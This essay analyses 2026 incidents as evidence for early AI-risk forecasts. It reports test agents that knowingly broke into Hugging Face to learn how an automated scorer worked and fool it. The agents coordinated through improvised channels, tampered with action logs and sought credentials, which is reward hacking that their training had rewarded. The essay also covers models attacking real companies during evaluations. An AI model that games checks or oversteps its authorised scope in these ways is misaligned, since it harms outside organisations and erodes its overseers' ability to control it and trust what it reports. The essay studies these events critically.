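Yudkowsky himself had reasoned in a similar way. In the 1999 essay that Garfinkel quotes, he hoped that superintelligence would arrive before nanotechnology destroyed the world, and his institute began as an attempt to build superintelligence in time. He was therefore in a good position to know how fear of one technology can lead someone to rush the development of another. If we credit him with foreseeing the race, we should also consider whether he helped start it.

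A successful forecast is weaker evidence of insight if it influenced the outcome, because even an author with no understanding of AI could have caused that outcome. In the earlier example, the surprising conduct had a 0.3 chance of happening if the authors were unreliable. Suppose their warnings alone raised this to 0.6, by persuading rich people that AI was powerful and that somebody else was about to build it. The success would then raise the probability of the misalignment claim from 0.35 to only 0.40, instead of 0.49.

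The same reasoning applies to the suggestion that Yudkowsky's arguments against boxing discouraged people from working on containment, though that effect was probably small. His influence on racing could have been larger, because the founders of the leading laboratories were unusually likely to have read him.

Warnings can also prevent what they predict. Many people who work on safety at AI companies went there because of arguments like Yudkowsky's, and they may have helped bring about the pauses and shelved releases of 2026. If so, the forecasts partly caused those episodes, and it would be unfair to count the episodes simply as misses.

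Garfinkel argued that an author's influence on the world should not affect how much we trust his beliefs. He imagined that Yudkowsky had published nothing, and that a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into people's heads. A commenter replied that choosing to publish those ideas showed good judgment about what mattered. This is fair, but recognizing that a subject deserves far more attention is again a different skill from predicting what people will find when they look into it.

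## Separating evidence about developers from evidence about models in the 2026 incidents

The early writers' record is indirect evidence about the goals of AI systems. The 2026 incidents are more direct evidence, because they involved AI systems doing things nobody had asked them to do.

A company's decision to connect a chatbot to the internet is mostly evidence about the company, because the chatbot made no choice. When a model breaks into a system, usually the developer has made a mistake and the model has taken advantage of it. A break-in can therefore support both the claim that developers are careless and the claim that AI systems will be misaligned.

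Suppose again that there is a 0.8 chance that a developer is careless and, independently, a 0.3 chance that its models are misaligned. Suppose also that a break-in has a probability of 0.2 if both are true, 0.02 if only one is, and 0.001 if neither is. After a break-in, the probability of carelessness rises to about 0.98 and the probability of misalignment to about 0.81.

The second figure depends on how often a well-aligned model would break in after a developer's lapse. If that probability is 0.15 rather than 0.02, the probability of misalignment rises only to about 0.37. People who call the incidents ordinary security failures are in effect assuming the higher value, 0.15, though hardly anyone says so.

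### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on what had gone wrong while its agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, released its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information, but it did not pay them.

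OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. According to METR, roughly 95% were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Each agent had instructions to attack its target through one specified weakness, and a warning that it would fail if it used any other method. The assignment did not include attacking Hugging Face. But many agents had tasks that were impossible to do in the permitted way, and they began looking for ways to cheat.

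Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of the tasks. They wrote in their reasoning that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by a forbidden method, so they did not simply submit the answers. Because OpenAI had set up no such check, the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

METR concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. It had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The scorer was among the reasons for 97 of them, and finding solutions or other agents' attempts was among the reasons for 89. The scorer was the main reason for about 60, and solutions or attempts for about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI puts more weight on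 the search for solutions. On either account, the agents broke into another company to get a passing score.

The agents also knew they were going beyond their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote in its reasoning. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. These findings supersede a Fortune (2026) report, written before the investigation, which suggested that the models might not have considered their actions cheating.

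A few agents held back. One saw the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and found none that actually alerted one.

METR had too much material to read by hand, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis, but warned that it might have missed some and that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. If that skewed the results, it probably made the agents look better than they were.

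### What OpenAI had left undone

OpenAI had switched off several safeguards so that the test would measure everything its models could do. The agents ran without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests, the standing instructions that OpenAI's products use, or the "auto-review" system in which a second model checks risky actions. Removing safeguards for such a test is reasonable if the test environment is secure, but OpenAI had reason to doubt that this one was.

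Agents in training had been leaving each other messages since May, and by 26 May an internal team had seen some of this activity, along with unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm that responders traced to the same kind of test. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, tightened access and restarted the tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July.

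OpenAI did not notice anything more until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI wrote that the people in charge of incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages at the time. It also thought that the monitoring of agents' reasoning it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

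This is strong evidence for one part of the institutional claim, that developers would neglect containment, and it is better evidence than ChatGPT plugins. OpenAI had built a container, seen agents get out of it, repaired it and resumed within two days. The old forecasts had left out a case much like this one.

### Breaches in other tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had reached the internet from, or while working with, a test environment run by another company.

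Fortune (2026) wrote that the models "broke out" of the environment. Anthropic blamed a "configuration error" that had accidentally given them internet access, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). The difference matters because a model using access it was given by mistake is weaker evidence about the model than one bypassing a restriction to get that access.

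Anthropic's tests were also supposed to involve only fictional targets. A model that attacked a real company while believing it was part of the exercise would have made a factual mistake, and may have had the goal its testers gave it. Its behavior after finding evidence that the company was real is much better evidence about the model. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the three models involved, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal prototype, each behaved differently at that point.

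According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and identified six affected runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate measures how often the whole accident happened. To learn about the models, we would need to know how many runs gave a model both a route to a real system and some sign that the system was real, and in how many of those the model carried on. If only six runs met both conditions, the accident would be rare because the environment seldom allowed it, not because the models showed restraint.

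In a third case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. One model took 17 of these actions and another took 2. A company's poor monitoring cannot explain them because they happened in the institute's own tests, although the institute could have made mistakes too.

The table sorts the main facts by what they are evidence about.

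| Case | The developer or tester | The model | Either or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI missed or did not act on warnings, and restarted the tests two days after finding a serious compromise | Agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined it; they tried to fool the scorer and told no human | Impossible tasks; training that rewarded cheating; requests from other agents |
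| Anthropic | A configuration error opened a route to the internet | What each model did once its target looked real | Attacks made before there was any sign that the target was real |
| UK AI Security Institute | Any gap in the test environment that made the actions possible | Any difference between the two models in runs of the same kind | The 19 actions themselves |

### Lapses that shape the model

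The facts in the last column are the hardest to interpret, and some are among the most important. Including impossible tasks was a flaw in the test. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

The agents might well have behaved if every task had been possible, so the flaw in the test explains when they cheated. But they could have reported that they were stuck, and the flaw doesn't explain why they rarely gave up and cheated instead.

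OpenAI found part of that explanation in its own training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original and copied it, and training rewarded it for a perfect answer. In another task, an agent could not carry out an instruction with the tools it had, so it took control of parts of its environment that it was not supposed to touch. Training rewarded that too. Both behaviours became more common over training runs that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

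The company had also trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool. Some models learned to collaborate through improvised channels too, and training rewarded this. A researcher suggested to METR that collaboration training might explain why agents obeyed requests from strangers on the message board.

In these cases, the developer's lapse helped to produce the model's disposition. This connection would make carelessness evidence for misalignment, and the support for it comes from a company's examination of its own training runs. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

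The implications for alignment difficulty are less clear. A company could fix a training task that rewards cheating once it found the task, and OpenAI said it had patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it had observed. But it also said the scale of its training made it difficult to ensure that an agent could solve every problem in the intended way. If a few bad tasks among many are enough to teach a model to cheat, even a careful company may have trouble preventing this. OpenAI did not publish enough information to determine how many bad tasks it took.

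### Comparisons that would separate the two

To separate the developer's part in an incident from the model's, researchers should change one while keeping the other the same. They could give different models the same tasks in the same environment. If one model attacks outsiders and another doesn't, the environment alone can't have caused the attack. Or they could give the same model different instructions or safeguards, which would show how much its behaviour depends on choices the developer makes after training.

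The Hugging Face figures are too incomplete for a comparison of the first kind. One model supplied about 95% of the agents involved and another about 5%, but METR did not report each model's share of all the agents that OpenAI launched. If those shares were also 95% and 5%, the two models were equally likely to take part. The agents also had different amounts of time to work, and OpenAI found that they were more likely to join the message board the longer they could reason.

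The UK figures have the same problem. Whether seventeen actions against two is decisive depends on how the 122 runs were divided. The divisions below are invented examples.

| Runs by the model with 17 actions | Runs by the model with 2 actions | Actions per run, first model | Actions per run, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 61 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 109 | 13 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 118 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

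With an equal division, the first model misbehaved more than eight times as often as the other. With the second division, the two misbehaved at about the same rate, and with the third, the other model misbehaved more often.

Counting actions also exaggerates how much evidence there is, because an agent that has broken one rule may go on to break several more in the same run. All 19 actions came from 10 runs. If each run used a single model, the model with two actions accounts for one or two of those runs, and the other for eight or nine. If both models had 61 runs and were equally prone to misbehave, a split of 8 to 2 or more uneven would happen about 11% of the time, and a split of 9 to 1 or more uneven about 2% of the time. Either split would suggest a difference between the models, but less strongly than the 17-to-2 split in actions appears to.

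After the incident, OpenAI tried a comparison of the second kind. It built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task, and ran it with the instructions and software that its products use. In preliminary experiments, this setup could reduce the rate to less than a hundredth of the rate in the plainer research setup. If that result holds up, OpenAI could have prevented most of the misbehaviour with measures it already had, which supports the view that the incident was OpenAI's fault.

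But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so we can't tell which made the difference. Testing all four combinations of old and new instructions and software would settle that. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when a company runs many agents. If 5% of 20,000 agents would attack an outside system under the research setup, a hundredfold reduction would lower the number from 1,000 to 10. Ten could still matter, because in July one agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others.

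A model that attacks other companies unless its developer reminds it to stay within bounds also has a disposition most people would not want. The research instructions had already named the only permitted method. It would be useful to know whether the product instructions work by making the model care about limits or by telling it that cheating won't earn the score.

How willing the agents appear also depends on which agents are counted. About 1,200 of at least 20,000 agents used the message board, or at most about 6%. Of the 533 that had been on it for some hours before the attack, over 90% took part. Most agents may never have seen the board, so the second figure comes closer to showing what these models do when they have the opportunity, although it covers agents that had mostly been cheating already.

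Before the August investigation, The Decoder reported that METR wanted companies to look into the "motives" behind such incidents and how training and deployment had produced them, ideally with independent researchers. METR's own investigation at OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Those two questions bear most directly on the misalignment claim, and we have only OpenAI's account of the first.

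### Three readings of the same events

The readings in public debate mostly differ over which facts to treat as the explanation and which as background.

People who think the incidents vindicate early warnings begin with what the agents did. One commentator on AI risk complained that sceptics kept calling the behaviour an obvious result of how companies train AI, as if that were reassuring. He compared them to people who say that of course dragons burn down the town if nobody chains them properly, and then keep breeding bigger dragons. If the behaviour was obvious, he argued, people should expect worse from more capable systems.

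The same commentator described an accidental test of whether the behaviour had looked obvious beforehand. Before the details were public, someone who knew of them but could not reveal them had given the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a toned-down version as fiction, and it sounded outlandish. That reaction is better evidence of surprise than later recollections, because hindsight could not have affected it. It's only one conversation, though, and a technology writer on the other side said that nothing had surprised him except possibly the attempts to alter logs. Surprise also doesn't show which claim to believe, since a listener might have found the story outlandish because they thought no company would be so careless.

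The second reading treats the break-in as an ordinary security failure. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance, and the warnings that OpenAI missed. Kaplan's remark about a total failure of the test environment fits this reading, as does Anthropic's configuration error. The reading is right about what would have stopped the attack, since OpenAI's agents would not have been inside Hugging Face in July if the company had halted its tests in June.

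Calling the incident a security failure is incomplete because that explains how the attack was possible but not why the agents attacked. In most security failures the attacker is someone else, but here the company's own agents attacked, against their instructions. The explanation fits Anthropic's case better, since the testers had asked for attacks and only the targets were wrong, at least until a model had evidence that the targets were real.

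Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues both that companies are responsible for what their models do and that the models are not fully under their control. The columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, was answering people on social media who had dismissed the incident, some of them as marketing for OpenAI's powerful models. He replied that it would be odd for the company to advertise that it had lost control of its agents and not noticed for days.

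Another critic told the columnist that talk of intent was a category error because "the only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action." He answered that training had taught the models to achieve objectives. METR's later account of the instructions is a stronger answer, because agents whose intent came only from the prompt would have used the permitted method or failed. Agents that joined the board later also had requests from other agents to follow, but the agent that founded it had received none there.

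I think Platformer's reading is the best of the three, and the August reports strengthen it. The column mainly argued that a company and its model can both be at fault. OpenAI has since shown that the company's fault partly caused the model's, because its training rewarded models for cheating. Anyone who blames only the company therefore has to explain why a model with that training isn't misaligned, while blaming only the model ignores where it learned this behavior.

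### Whether this is the misalignment they forecast

The attack was misalignment by the definition used here. The agents pursued a goal that OpenAI did not intend, making a scorer accept work they had not done, and did so in a dangerous way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". However, the misalignment claim is about advanced AI in general, so the behavior of a few models in a flawed test can support it but not establish it.

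The early writers also had more specific expectations. Omohundro, for example, expected AI systems to gather resources, and one METR finding matches this fairly well. Of the 100 agents whose reasons METR examined, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, often without a clear idea of how these would help.

The incidents gave less support to his expectation that AI systems would protect themselves. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own runs, because the results might help others. "Sacrifice rational," one of them concluded. Many already thought their own score was lost, so the sacrifice was sometimes small. Even so, a system that cared only about its own survival or score would have had little reason to volunteer.

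The agents also did not behave as Bostrom's treacherous turn would require. At least a fifth of those METR studied showed an interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% managed it in small tests, but they were trying to fool the automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people, and the agents wrote out their plans in reasoning that their developers could read. An AI waiting for a chance to turn on its developers would keep its plans hidden. METR could not rule out that it had missed better-hidden cases.

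The incident is stronger evidence against one of the sceptics' arguments than against any of the forecasts. Pinker had argued that a brilliant AI would understand what people meant by a request. These agents apparently did understand which method the testers wanted, and they discussed the restriction at length, but they still put great effort into getting around it.

The July incidents can be explained by agents wanting to pass a test, which is far from wanting to take over the world. But the early arguments for danger didn't depend on an AI wanting to take over. They held that an AI with a narrow goal might do great harm in pursuing it, and agents that break into a company for clues about a scoring program are a small example of that pattern. The catastrophe claim depends on whether the pattern would continue in systems capable of irreversible harm, and we can't learn that from today's agents.

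It would be stronger evidence if a model did the same after its developer had removed the rewards for cheating and given it clear limits and a task it could complete. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra later also failed to stay reliably within its authority, which suggests that the problem was not confined to one research prototype. But OpenAI has not published how it trained Astra, so the behavior could have come from the same flaws in training or persisted despite better training.
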